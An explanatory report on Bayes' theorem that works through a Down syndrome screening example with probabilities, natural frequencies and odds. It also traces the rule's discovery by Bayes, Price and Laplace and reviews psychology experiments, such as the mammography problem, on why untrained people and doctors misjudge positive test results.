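# How people learn Bayes' theorem

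## The theorem in one worked example

Bayes' theorem is a formula for calculating how probable a hypothesis is given some evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman whose essay on the problem was published after his death. Doctors need the theorem to interpret a positive test, courts need it to weigh a DNA match, and Bayesian statistics is based on it. The mathematics is simple, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the theorem "a mathematical triviality".

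People still find the theorem hard. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites estimates that about 4% of people solve a standard problem when its numbers are percentages, and about 24% when they are counts. Psychologists have studied the difficulty since the 1970s, and teachers have tried to reduce it with counts, diagrams, guided discovery and betting odds. Much of this work also bears on whether anyone, including people who are strong in mathematics, finds the rule without a teacher.

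Readers need four pieces of mathematics to follow the research. All four require only school arithmetic, and one example can illustrate them. The example comes from *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025), which compares training courses for law and medical students. A group of pregnant women take the triple test, a prenatal screening test for Down syndrome. In 3% of the pregnancies, the child has Down syndrome. The probability of a positive test is 75% if the child has Down syndrome and 5% if the child does not. If a woman from the group tests positive, what is the probability that her child has Down syndrome?

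The 3% is the base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the population. The 75% is the test's true-positive rate and the 5% its false-positive rate. (These are numbers to practise on, and better tests exist. In Health Quality Ontario's *Noninvasive Prenatal Testing for Trisomies 21, 18, and 13, Sex Chromosome Aneuploidies*, the detection rate of a newer blood test for Down syndrome is 99.5%.)

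### With probabilities

Courses tend to teach the ideas in the same order. In *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, a reading for an MIT course, Orloff and Bloom start with conditional probability, then cover the multiplication rule and the law of total probability before Bayes' theorem. Huang follows the same order in *Conditional Probabilities, Independence, Bayes Rule*, a University of Chicago lecture. There are exceptions, such as Tsun's *Conditional Probability*, a set of slides for a University of Washington course. Tsun puts the theorem before the law of total probability, so students meet the formula before they have a general way to calculate its denominator.

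The conditional probability of A given B, for which the notation is P(A|B), is the probability of A among the cases in which B holds:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

The proviso is needed because A cannot have a share of zero cases. In the screening problem, let H be the hypothesis that the child has Down syndrome and E the evidence, a positive test. The 75% is then P(E|H), the share of affected pregnancies that test positive, and the 5% is P(E|not H), the share of unaffected pregnancies that test positive. The woman wants to know P(H|E), the share of positive tests that come from affected pregnancies. Anyone who answers "75%" has mistaken P(E|H) for P(H|E), an error called the transposed conditional.

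Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(B) produces the multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B).

The probability that a pregnancy is affected and tests positive is 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.0225. The probability that it is unaffected and tests positive is 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485. Teachers often draw this as a tree whose trunk splits into an affected branch (3%) and an unaffected branch (97%). Each branch splits again into positive and negative, and the student multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability at its end.

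The law of total probability is about adding the ends of those paths together. Every positive test comes from an affected pregnancy or an unaffected one, and never from both, so

P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H) = 0.0225 + 0.0485 = 0.071.

About 7.1% of all the women test positive. The law also works with more than two hypotheses, as long as they are mutually exclusive and cover every case.

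Bayes' theorem now takes two lines. "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so the multiplication rule gives two ways of writing its probability:

P(A|B) × P(B) = P(A and B) = P(B|A) × P(A).

Dividing by P(B) leaves

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B).

That is the complete proof. With H and E in place of A and B, the woman's answer is

P(H|E) = 0.75 × 0.03 / 0.071 = 0.0225 / 0.071 = 0.3169,

or about 31.7%. The usual names for the parts are the prior for P(H), here 3%, the likelihood for P(E|H), here 75%, and the posterior for P(H|E). The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards.

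The law of total probability plays no part in the proof. It comes in when somebody wants a number out of the formula and has to find P(E). Many textbooks merge the two steps and print the result as a single expression:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)].

Most students have to memorise this version, which looks much more forbidding than the argument behind it. The top of the fraction is one path through the tree, and the bottom is that path plus the other one that ends in a positive test.

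### With 10,000 pregnancies

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Out of 10,000 pregnancies, 300 are affected and 9,700 are not. The test is positive for 75% of the affected pregnancies, or 225, and for 5% of the unaffected ones, or 485. The rest of the table follows by subtraction and addition.

| | Down syndrome | No Down syndrome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 225 | 485 | 710 |
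| Negative test | 75 | 9,215 | 9,290 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 710 women with a positive test, 225 are carrying an affected child. That is 31.7%, the same as before, because dividing the top and bottom of 225/710 by 10,000 gives 0.0225/0.071. The law of total probability is now just the sum 225 + 485. The table also gives the probability that the child is affected after a negative test, which is 75/9,290, or about 0.8%.

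Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. Steib and colleagues describe them as pairs of whole numbers, "a out of b", that refer to one concrete sample of individuals. Using a single sample preserves the base rate, as in "225 out of 300 affected women and 485 out of 9,700 unaffected women". The base rate is lost in "75 out of 100 affected women and 5 out of 100 unaffected women", which treats the two groups as if they were the same size.

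The counts also show why the answer is much lower than most people expect. False positives outnumber true positives by more than two to one because the 5% false-positive rate, though much lower than the 75% true-positive rate, applies to a group more than thirty times as large.

### With odds

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Before the test, the odds that the child has Down syndrome are 3:97. To see what the test does to them, write out Bayes' theorem once for H and once for not-H, and divide the first equation by the second. P(E) is the denominator of both, so it cancels:

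P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)].

In words, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and for a positive triple test it is 75:5, or 15. Multiplying left by left and right by right,

3:97 × 75:5 = 225:485.

The numbers in the odds, 225 and 485, are the true and false positives from the table. Dividing the first by the sum of the two turns the odds back into a probability: 225/(225 + 485) = 225/710 = 31.7%. All three methods end in the same fraction. The sum 225 + 485 is the law of total probability again, which the odds form postpones until the last step. It isn't needed if the answer is left as odds of roughly 1 to 2.

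The odds form also separates information about the test (the 15) from information about the women who take it (the 3:97), which the long formula mixes together. If the same test, with the same two rates, were given to a group in which half the pregnancies were affected, the prior odds would be 1:1, the posterior odds would be 15:1, and the probability of an affected pregnancy after a positive result would be about 94%. The base rate changes what a positive result means without changing how good the test is.

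### The missing denominator

A beginner who knows the formula still has to find P(E). Fenwick and colleagues note that textbook problems rarely state this probability, so the solver has to build it from the case where the hypothesis is true and the case where it is false. The screening problem gives 3%, 75% and 5%, but not the 7.1% for P(E) or the 97% needed to calculate it. The solver must realise that a number is missing, work out which one, subtract, multiply twice and add, all before the division, which looks like the formula's main step.

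Talboy and Schneider (2022), in *Reference Dependence in Bayesian Reasoning*, regard the total number of people who test positive as the most critical of the values that problems leave out. They argue that people miss it because the problems group the numbers by condition (affected or not affected) but ask about people grouped by test result. Beginners keep the original grouping, so they divide by a total already on the page, such as the 300 affected pregnancies, and get the true-positive rate again.

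The evidence for this is fairly good. In Talboy and Schneider's first experiment, 589 undergraduates solved problems that used counts and required little or no calculation, and their wrong answers were nearly always numbers copied from the problem, not arithmetic slips. The researchers were surprised by how often people divided by the whole sample, the equivalent of answering "225 out of 10,000". Some of that was due to the wording, which asked people to imagine a new sample before they answered, and a second experiment confirmed that this drew attention to the sample's overall size. Earlier experiments that drew attention to the group who test positive raised average accuracy to 80% or more, though sorting a problem by test result also gives the solver the total that is normally missing.

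The typical wrong answers fit the same account. Steib and colleagues list seven for the screening problem, drawing on earlier research into people's errors.

| Wrong answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 75% | true positives out of all affected pregnancies (225/300) |
| 70% | true-positive rate minus false-positive rate |
| 46.39% | true positives divided by false positives (225/485) |
| 42.25% | all affected pregnancies divided by all positives (300/710) |
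| 7.1% | all positives out of everyone (710/10,000) |
| 3% | the base rate, unchanged |
| 2.25% | true positives out of everyone (225/10,000) |

Three of the seven answers (75%, 46.39% and 2.25%) have the correct numerator, 225, and the wrong denominator. The 46.39% is the correct odds, 225:485, misread as a probability. The list does not show how common each error is, so we cannot tell from it how much of the difficulty lies in the denominator. It does suggest that many people who fail have done part of the problem correctly.

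### Four achievements

"Learning Bayes' theorem" can mean several things, and a student may manage one without the others. 3Blue1Brown's *Bayes' theorem*, an online mathematics lesson, separates three levels of understanding: knowing the parts of the formula well enough to put numbers in, understanding why the formula is true, and recognising when to use it. Learning the theorem can also mean learning to revise a belief.

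Computing an answer means getting from 3%, 75% and 5% to 31.7%. A memorised formula or table is enough for that. Computing is also the easiest of the four to test, which is probably why so much of the evidence concerns it.

Understanding why the formula is true means being able to rebuild it, either from the two ways of writing P(A and B) or from a picture of 10,000 pregnancies. It also lets a student explain why the denominator includes the 485 women. Students who have only memorised the formula may be unable to explain this, and they will have no way to rebuild the formula if they forget it.

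Recognising when the theorem applies is harder to teach from a worksheet, because students can see from the heading that it does. Outside the classroom, a woman may hear only that her test was positive and that it "catches 75% of cases". She has to notice for herself that this does not tell her how likely she is to have the condition, and that she also needs the base rate and the false-positive rate.

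Revising a belief means starting with an opinion and changing it by the right amount after seeing evidence. The screening problem does not test this. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, points out that solvers of the standard problems get all the information at once and are never asked what they believed beforehand. In Mandel's view, these problems measure how well people combine statistics, and "statistical inference" would be a better name than "Bayesian reasoning".

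Mandel adds that a base rate need not be anybody's prior. A woman knows things about herself that may put her risk above or below her group's average. If she had good reason to start from 10% instead of 3%, and the test's two rates were the same for her, a positive result would raise her odds from 1:9 to 15:9. Her posterior would be 62.5%, about twice the textbook answer. Choosing a prior is part of revising a belief, but in the textbook problem the prior is already given.

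Yu and Ebeling (2026), in *Active Learning with Bayesian Reasoning*, observe that many introductory statistics courses teach the theorem only as a formula derived from conditional probability, and never invite students to think in terms of prior and posterior beliefs. The MIT course teaches the theorem in its third class and fully explains the terms "prior", "likelihood" and "posterior" in its eleventh. There, Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors*, set out the calculation as a table with a row for each hypothesis. Each row holds a prior, a likelihood and their product, and the products add up to the theorem's denominator. Orloff and Bloom also apologise for the word "likelihood", which means the same as "probability" in everyday English, and say they would rather have called it the "Bayes' term".

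To revise a belief, a student needs a rule beyond the theorem and its arithmetic, known as updating or conditionalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this rule as a separate norm alongside the laws of probability.

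## How Bayes and Laplace found the rule

Thomas Bayes and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace are the earliest people known to have worked out the rule without being taught it. Probability theory was about a century old by then. It is usually dated to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged letters about gambling problems, and Christiaan Huygens published a textbook on games of chance in 1657. Bayes's essay appeared in 1763, two years after his death, and Laplace published his own version in 1774.

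For most of that century, mathematicians worked on what historians call direct problems. Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021) explain the term in *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?* with an urn of coloured balls. In the direct problem, we know the mixture of colours and calculate the chances of various draws. In the inverse problem, we see only the draws and work out the probable mixture.

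Two mathematicians came close to the inverse problem, as Diniz and Bellhouse (2022) recount in *Mr. Bayes and the classics*. Before 1690, Jakob Bernoulli proved that over a long run of trials, an event's frequency will very probably be close to its probability. He hoped to use the result in reverse, to infer an unknown probability from a frequency, and argued about this with the philosopher Leibniz. Abraham De Moivre later made Bernoulli's calculation much more precise. The 1738 edition of his *The Doctrine of Chances* advertised an answer to "what reasonable Conjectures may be derived from Experiments".

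However, both men's calculations start from a known probability. If a coin is fair, De Moivre's method gives the chance that 1,000 tosses will produce between 450 and 550 heads. It does not give the chance that a coin is nearly fair when 1,000 tosses have produced 520 heads, because that also depends on a prior, which is how probable each kind of coin was before the tosses. Treating one chance as the other is the transposed conditional again, though it does little harm when the number of trials is very large.

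### Bayes's two arguments

Bayes was a Nonconformist minister who studied De Moivre's book in the 1740s. In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, he starts from the number of times an event of unknown probability has happened and failed to happen, and asks for the chance that this probability lies between any two given values.

The essay defines probability by the fair price of a bet. If £3 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £12 when some event happens, the event's probability is 3/12. Bayes's friend Richard Price, who edited the essay, wrote that Bayes chose this definition to avoid disputes about the word "probability", which people used differently for past facts and future ones. A ticket can have a fair price whether the bet is about a past fact or a future one.

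The third proposition is the multiplication rule. Suppose a ticket pays £12 if two events happen, one after the other. The first has a probability of 1/2, and if it happens, the second has a probability of 1/3. The ticket will be worth £4 if the first event happens and nothing if it fails, so its fair price at the start is £2. At that price the holder stands to gain £2 or lose £2 on the first event, which suits an even chance. The probability of both events is therefore 2/12, which is 1/2 × 1/3. Bayes proves this for any numbers, and then divides to get the probability of the second event given the first:

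P(second | first) = P(both) / P(first).

A modern reader would get the probability of the first event given the second by swapping the words "first" and "second". Bayes instead started again with a different game. Whether each event happens is decided afresh every day, and the player waits for the first day on which the second event happens. The player wins if the first event also happened that day.

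The screening problem fits this game. Imagine that a clinic tests one pregnancy a day and stops at the first positive result, and that the player wins if that child has Down syndrome. Let x be the chance of winning. On the first day there is a 2.25% chance that the child is affected and the test positive, which wins the game. There is a 92.9% chance that the test is negative, in which case the player is back at the start with the same chance x. So

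x = 0.0225 + 0.929x,

which gives x = 0.0225/0.071, or 31.7%. In general, x is P(both) / P(second).

That is the chance of winning before the game begins. Bayes wanted the chance after the player hears that the second event has happened but before the player knows about the first. He argued that the news should leave the value of the bet unchanged. If the news made the player value the bet less, the player would pay to return to the starting position, and would pay again each time the same news arrived, which Bayes called "evidently absurd". A similar absurdity follows if the news made the player value the bet more. Bayes then stated in his fifth proposition that someone who learns that the second event has happened, and guesses that the first has happened too, is right with probability P(both) / P(second).

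The statistician Glenn Shafer has examined why Bayes needed both arguments and whether they work. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, points out that eighteenth-century writers did not begin with a complete set of joint probabilities, as modern textbooks do. They built joint probabilities up from simpler ones. For them, the probability of the second event given the first was just its probability at a later stage of the game, once the first event had happened. The game has no stage at which the second event is settled and the first is still open. Only the player's knowledge of the first event is incomplete, so Bayes had to argue from what the player knows. (Students still have trouble with this reversal of time order, as a classroom problem about drawing balls will show.)

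Shafer (1982), in *Bayes's Two Arguments for The Rule of Conditioning*, concluded that the first argument becomes rigorous if we draw the events as a tree that branches in the order in which they are settled. Shafer thought the second argument fails at updating, the step from the ratio to what a person should believe on hearing the news. The ratio itself is not in doubt, since anyone who plays the daily game many times will win about 31.7% of the games.

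Shafer accepts the step only if there is a protocol, a rule fixed in advance for what the person might learn and when. Suppose the clinic phones every woman who tests positive. A woman who gets a call can then use the 31.7%. If the clinic phones only some of them, and chooses partly by what it knows about the child, the 31.7% may not apply to a woman who gets a call. Bayes's essay has no such condition. Modern defences of updating use other arguments, which this report discusses with the experiments on bags of poker chips.

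Price added a footnote with a shorter proof of the fifth proposition. The proof treats the two events as settled at the same time, so it needs only the multiplication rule and one division, much like the modern proof.

### The table

Bayes could now take on the inverse problem. He imagined a square table, so level that a ball thrown onto it is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws a ball and draws a line parallel to the table's left side through the place where it stops. They then throw another ball several times and count how often it stops to the left of the line. A second person, who is told only the counts, has to judge where the line is.

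The line's position is the unknown cause. If the line is 70% of the way across the table, each later throw has a 70% chance of stopping to its left. A random throw decided the line's position, so Bayes had a prior before the counting started, in which every position was equally probable.

In the simplest case, a single throw stops left of the line, and the problem is to find the probability that the line is more than halfway across. Let x be the line's position, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The likelihood of the observed throw is then x. Bayes plotted the likelihood as a curve, here the straight line y = x, and compared areas under it. The area between 1/2 and 1 is 3/8 and the whole area is 1/2, so the probability is 3/4.

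After p throws land to the left and q to the right, the height of the curve is proportional to x^p × (1 − x)^q. The probability that the line lies between any two points is the area under the curve between them divided by the total area. This total area corresponds to P(E), because it adds up the probability of the evidence over every possible position of the line.

For most real events, no random throw supplies the prior. According to Price, Bayes at first assumed that every value of an unknown probability was equally likely, but later worried that not everybody would find this reasonable. He took the assumption out of the mathematics and defended it in a separate note. There he argued that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect one number of successes in n trials more than another. Every count from 0 to n is also equally likely on the table, so Bayes applied the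 table's rule to unknown events in general.

### Price's half of the paper

The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler, in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (2018), credits Price with about half of Bayes's published paper, including the appendix that contains all the numerical examples. Stigler argues that Price wanted to answer David Hume's essay against miracles by showing that even a very long run of regular experience leaves some chance of an exception.

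In one example, a person new to the world sees the sun set and has no idea whether it will return. Price did not count the sun's first appearance, because before it the person could not have asked the question. After one return, the odds are 3 to 1 (the 3/4 from the table) that another return is more likely than not. After two returns the odds are 7 to 1, and after ten they are 2,047 to 1. Unlike the screening problem, this example is about revising a belief.

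In another example, someone listens to the results of a lottery without knowing how many tickets win prizes. After hearing ten blanks and one prize, the listener guesses that the lottery has between 9 and 11 blanks for every prize. Price calculated that this guess has only about an 8% chance of being right. After 100 blanks and 10 prizes, the chance is still only 25%. Price expected these low chances to surprise most readers, and took this as a sign of "how liable we are to be in error" without calculation. Psychologists began to test that kind of error about two centuries later.

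### Laplace's causes

The essay attracted little notice, and Gigerenzer and colleagues describe Laplace's work as an independent rediscovery. Laplace published his memoir on the subject in his mid-twenties. Stigler (1986) calls it the first widely read presentation of inverse probability in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*. Laplace described the topic as new in many respects (quoted in Gill, 2021, *Laplace's "Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens." (1774)*).

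Laplace's principle applies to an event that could have come from any of several causes. If the causes were equally probable beforehand, the probability of each one, given the event, is

P(cause | event) = P(event | cause) / [the sum of P(event | cause) over all the causes].

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, a book for general readers, Laplace later extended the rule to causes that are not equally likely. He multiplied each P(event | cause) by the prior probability of that cause, which gives Bayes' theorem in its modern form.

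One of the book's examples is an urn containing two balls, each either white or black. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. This result is certain if both balls are white, and has a probability of 1/4 if there is one ball of each colour. Laplace treated these two mixtures as equally probable beforehand. The two probabilities add up to 1 + 1/4 = 5/4, so the probability of two white balls is 1 ÷ 5/4 = 4/5, and the probability of one of each is 1/5. The chance that the next draw is also white is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

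The answer changes if someone filled the urn by tossing a fair coin for the colour of each ball, because a mixed pair is then twice as probable beforehand as two white balls.

| Contents of the urn | Probability of two white draws | Posterior with equal priors | Posterior with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two white | 1 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| One white, one black | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Two black | 0 | 0 | 0 |

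With coin tosses, the chance of another white draw falls from 9/10 to 5/6.

Laplace has a good claim to the theorem in its general form. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that the modern rule does not appear in Bayes's paper. Isaac Todhunter writes in *Bayes*, part of his 1865 history of probability, that Bayes began the investigation and Laplace stated the general principle.

### The long delay

Historians have also questioned whether Bayes was the first to solve the inverse problem. In 1749 the physician David Hartley wrote that "an ingenious Friend" had shown him a solution. Stigler suggested in 1983 that Nicholas Saunderson, a blind professor of mathematics at Cambridge, may have discovered it first, but *Who is the father of Bayesianism* (2026) describes the claim as contested.

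Saunderson died in 1739, and Stigler thought Hartley's book was largely complete by then. Diniz and Bellhouse cite later research that Hartley finished a new draft in the winter of 1747, around the time Bayes was working on the problem. They assume the friend was Bayes, and found minutes that place both men at a Royal Society meeting in 1742. Stigler's 2018 article also mentions evidence that Bayes told Hartley about the work. Even if Saunderson was first, the delay since Pascal and Fermat would be only about a decade shorter.

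Arguably, the rule was easy and people had merely overlooked it. The algebra is short. Bayes's definition of probability comes from the tradition of Pascal and Huygens, and the daily game needs only fair prices and one simple equation. Huygens could probably have solved an urn problem in 1657 if someone had told him the prior probability of each mixture. Laplace found the rule independently, only about 25 years after Bayes.

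Bernoulli and De Moivre were among the best mathematicians in the field and wanted to reason from observations to unknown probabilities, but they did not see that they needed a prior. Nobody is known to have posed the question in the general form that Bayes gave it until the 1740s. Huygens was also further from the rule than his arithmetic suggests. Shafer notes that before Bernoulli's book came out in 1713, people did not usually connect the value of a gamble with probability.

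Assigning a probability to an unknown cause troubled both Bayes and Laplace. Bayes moved his assumption about this probability into a note, and Laplace wrote in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781) that the subject depended on "a very delicate metaphysics".

The delay is weaker evidence about how hard the rule is for any one person. Few people worked on probability, and the games they studied usually had known chances, so they had little reason to ask the inverse question. Unlike ordinary beginners, Bayes and Laplace were also strong mathematicians who already knew the multiplication rule. The main obstacles for their predecessors seem to have been asking the right question and accepting a prior. In the screening problem, people are given both the question and the prior, so those obstacles cannot explain why most people still get it wrong.

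## The mammography problem before any teaching

Most of what psychologists know about how untrained people handle Bayes' theorem comes from the mammography problem and its variants. Researchers adapted the problem from the work of the physician David Eddy, and it has the same form as the Down syndrome problem. In the usual version, a 40-year-old woman who attends routine screening has a 1% probability of breast cancer. If she has cancer, the probability that her mammogram will be positive is 80%. If she doesn't, the probability is 9.6%. Her mammogram is positive. How likely is it that she has cancer?

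The natural-frequency version describes 1,000 women. Ten have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 get a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also get a positive mammogram. How many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer?

Both versions have the same answer:

0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8%

8 / (8 + 95) = 8 / 103 = 7.8%.

With counts, "8 out of 103" is a complete answer, and the only arithmetic is 8 + 95.

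### What doctors and students answered

In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard a similar question. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, and they asked how likely it is that a person who tests positive has the disease. They did not give the true-positive rate, so people had to assume that the test never misses a case. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 others test positive, so the probability is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got this right, and the most common answer was 95%.

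Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer to the mammography problem between 70% and 80%, about ten times too high. Eddy's survey was informal, but later results were no better. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 24 experienced physicians interpreted a screening test for colon cancer. The correct answer was about 5%, but the physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one came close.

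Psychologists of the time saw such answers as base-rate neglect, which means ignoring the base rate or giving it too little weight. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had concluded in 1972 that man "is not Bayesian at all", and their taxi problem is the classic example of this neglect. In a city where 15 of every 100 taxis are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue taxis blue and wrongly call 17 of the other 85 blue, so the probability that the taxi was blue is 12/29, or 41%. Anyone who answers 80% ignores how rare blue taxis are.

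The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage suspected that the wording caused the errors. For *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), they gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems, including the mammography and taxi problems. Most of the students studied psychology, and none knew Bayes' theorem. Each problem had four versions, and each student solved two of them, a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method.

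| Version | Numbers in the mammography problem | Correct across all 15 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, three numbers | 1%, 80%, 9.6% | 16% |
| Probabilities, two numbers | 10.3% test positive; 0.8% have cancer and test positive | 28% |
| Counts, three pairs | 10 of 1,000; 8 of 10; 95 of 990 | 46% |
| Counts, two pairs | 103 of 1,000 test positive; 8 of 1,000 have cancer and test positive | 50% |

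The 28% is hard to explain if the missing denominator is the main difficulty. That version gives both the 0.8% and P(E), which is 10.3%, so the solver only has to divide 0.8 by 10.3. Yet of 450 answers, 97 gave the equivalent of 0.8% and 79 multiplied the two numbers. Many people evidently did not see that the answer was a share of the positive tests.

Describing a group of people instead of one person is not enough to help. In a second study, 15 students at the University of Konstanz attempted 72 problems each. Half of the problems gave probabilities for one person, and half gave percentages of a group, such as "80% of women with breast cancer". The students produced 66 correct solutions with the first wording and 60 with the second. The sample was tiny, but the result is expected because 80% and 9.6% require the same calculation whether they describe one woman or many.

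Doctors also did better with counts. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave the colon cancer problem to another 24 physicians in natural frequencies, 16 solved it. This result may slightly overstate the benefit, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported a 46% success rate for physicians given counts across four diagnostic problems, the same as the Salzburg students'. Writers also often cite a rise from 21% to 87% among 160 gynaecologists, but that rise came after the doctors had learned to translate probabilities into counts (Gigerenzer, 2015, *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*).

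### A participant's own method

The Salzburg students found 69 correct solutions from the three probabilities alone, without knowing the theorem. One participant in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's research even invented a graphical version of it. The participant drew a beam to represent all possible cases and cut pieces from its two ends. The original problem was about German measles in pregnancy, but the method is easy to follow with the mammography numbers and a beam 100 cm long:

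1. Mark off 1 cm at the right end for the women with cancer.
2. Keep 80% of that piece, which is 0.8 cm.
3. Keep 9.6% of the other 99 cm, which is about 9.5 cm.
4. Divide the right-hand piece by the two pieces together: 0.8/10.3 = 7.8%.

This is the whole of the long formula, including the law of total probability in the last step. The participants rediscovered it without lessons, but the rediscovery was limited because the problem had already supplied the question and the prior. They also worked through at least 30 problems of the same type. The beam is a way of computing an answer, and inventing it doesn't show that someone would have noticed the need for it in a doctor's surgery.

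### The average over many experiments

In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 papers in a meta-analysis. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average success rate in the meta-analysis was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The Salzburg students did much better in both formats. This may be because they were paid volunteers who spent about an hour on each session and had to write down their working, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

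An earlier report on the project, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), found that the advantage of counts was smaller when problems used the two-number version and when both formats came with a diagram.

Diagrams seem to help about as much as counts do. According to Fenwick and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that diagrams raised success from 4% to 26% with probabilities and from 24% to 47% with counts. But with probabilities, some diagrams help much more than others. *Effects of visualizing statistical information* (Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier, 2015) tested tree diagrams and two-by-two tables, the diagrams that textbooks use most. These raised success from 26% to 51% with counts, but only from 2% to 6% with probabilities. In two later studies with 388 medical students, who had to combine the results of two tests, Binder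 and colleagues again found that trees with counts helped and trees with probabilities did not.

A likely reason is that some diagrams show counts even when the text gives only percentages. For example, a grid with a small figure for each woman shows how many women test positive. A probability tree just repeats the percentages.

Trees also have a weakness. The women who test positive are at the ends of two branches, one for those with cancer and one for those without, and nothing on the page joins them into one group. Eichler, Böcherer-Linder and Vogel (2020), in *Different Visualizations Cause Different Strategies When Dealing With Bayesian Situations*, gave 540 university students problems with counts and one of four diagrams. One diagram was a unit square, cut into rectangles so that the two groups of positives lie side by side. Students given the tree had more trouble finding the right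 denominator than those given the square, and more of them chose a wrong numerator.

### The wrong answers

People's mistakes fall into a few types. The table shows the answer each type would produce in the mammography problem, and how often the Salzburg students made that type of mistake in the three-number versions of all 15 problems.

| Method | Mammography answer | With probabilities (433 answers) | With counts (445 answers) |
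|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 7.8% | 69 | 204 |
| Transposed conditional: the true-positive rate | 80% | 67 | 36 |
| True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | 70.4% | 30 | 4 |
| Joint probability of cancer and a positive test | 0.8% | 39 | 20 |
| Base rate alone | 1% | 6 | 13 |

In another 32 answers with probabilities and 19 with counts, people started from the true-positive rate and adjusted it by up to five percentage points. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage could not identify the method behind 119 of the answers with probabilities.

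Base-rate neglect describes the largest group of errors when the problem is stated in probabilities, but not the difficulty as a whole. The transposed conditional and the subtraction both leave out the base rate, and together with the adjusted answers they make up 30% of the answers to that version. But someone who gives the joint probability has used the base rate correctly and forgotten the false positives, and someone who gives the base rate alone has ignored the test. When the problem is stated in counts, the solver can safely ignore the base rate because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it.

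The table also gives some reason to doubt Eddy's explanation of the physicians' answers. He thought they had transposed the conditional, which would give 80%. But subtracting one rate from the other gives 70.4%, which is also in the range he reported, so we can't tell from the range alone which mistake they made.

How much a mistake matters also depends on the numbers. In the Down syndrome problem, dividing true positives by false positives is a serious error because it gives 46% instead of 32%. In the mammography problem it gives 8/95, or 8.4%, which is close enough to the correct answer for most purposes. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage treat this division as a reasonable shortcut when false positives greatly outnumber true positives, and the Salzburg students mostly used it in such cases.

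In 2023 Jan Woike and colleagues looked for these methods in a much larger set of more than 10,000 responses to problems with probabilities. According to Fenwick and colleagues, the researchers calculated what each of six rules would give for each problem, and assigned a response to a rule only if the two matched to within 0.1%. The rules were Bayes' theorem, the four wrong methods in the table, and subtracting the false-positive rate from 100%. The last rule gives 90.4% in the mammography problem, and it would also explain the popular answer of 95% at Harvard.

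The six rules accounted for about 64% of the responses. In follow-up experiments, the people whose answers matched Bayes' theorem took longer, and most of them said they had used all three numbers. Lucky guesses are therefore an unlikely explanation, but Fenwick and colleagues point out that these results do not show how people combined the numbers. Some may have pictured a crowd of women without multiplying any probabilities.

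Individuals also tend to stick to their methods. In *Within-subject consistency and between-subject variability in Bayesian reasoning strategies*, Cohen and Staub (2015) gave each participant 36 problems with varying probabilities. Many participants consistently used just one of the three numbers, or added or subtracted two of them, but they differed widely in which ones they used. This makes average answers misleading. If half of a group says 80% and the other half says 1%, the average of about 40% looks like a compromise, even though nobody gave an answer near it.

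### Why counts help

Psychologists have argued for decades about why counts make the problem easier. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that human minds are adapted to frequencies, because for most of history people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, and percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. They imagine a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a disease. Eight of those 10 had a symptom, and so did 95 of the others. To judge a new patient with the symptom, the doctor needs to remember only the 8 and the 95. Someone who can do this may still fail with percentages, just as a calculator that can multiply gives wrong answers when the numbers are entered in binary.

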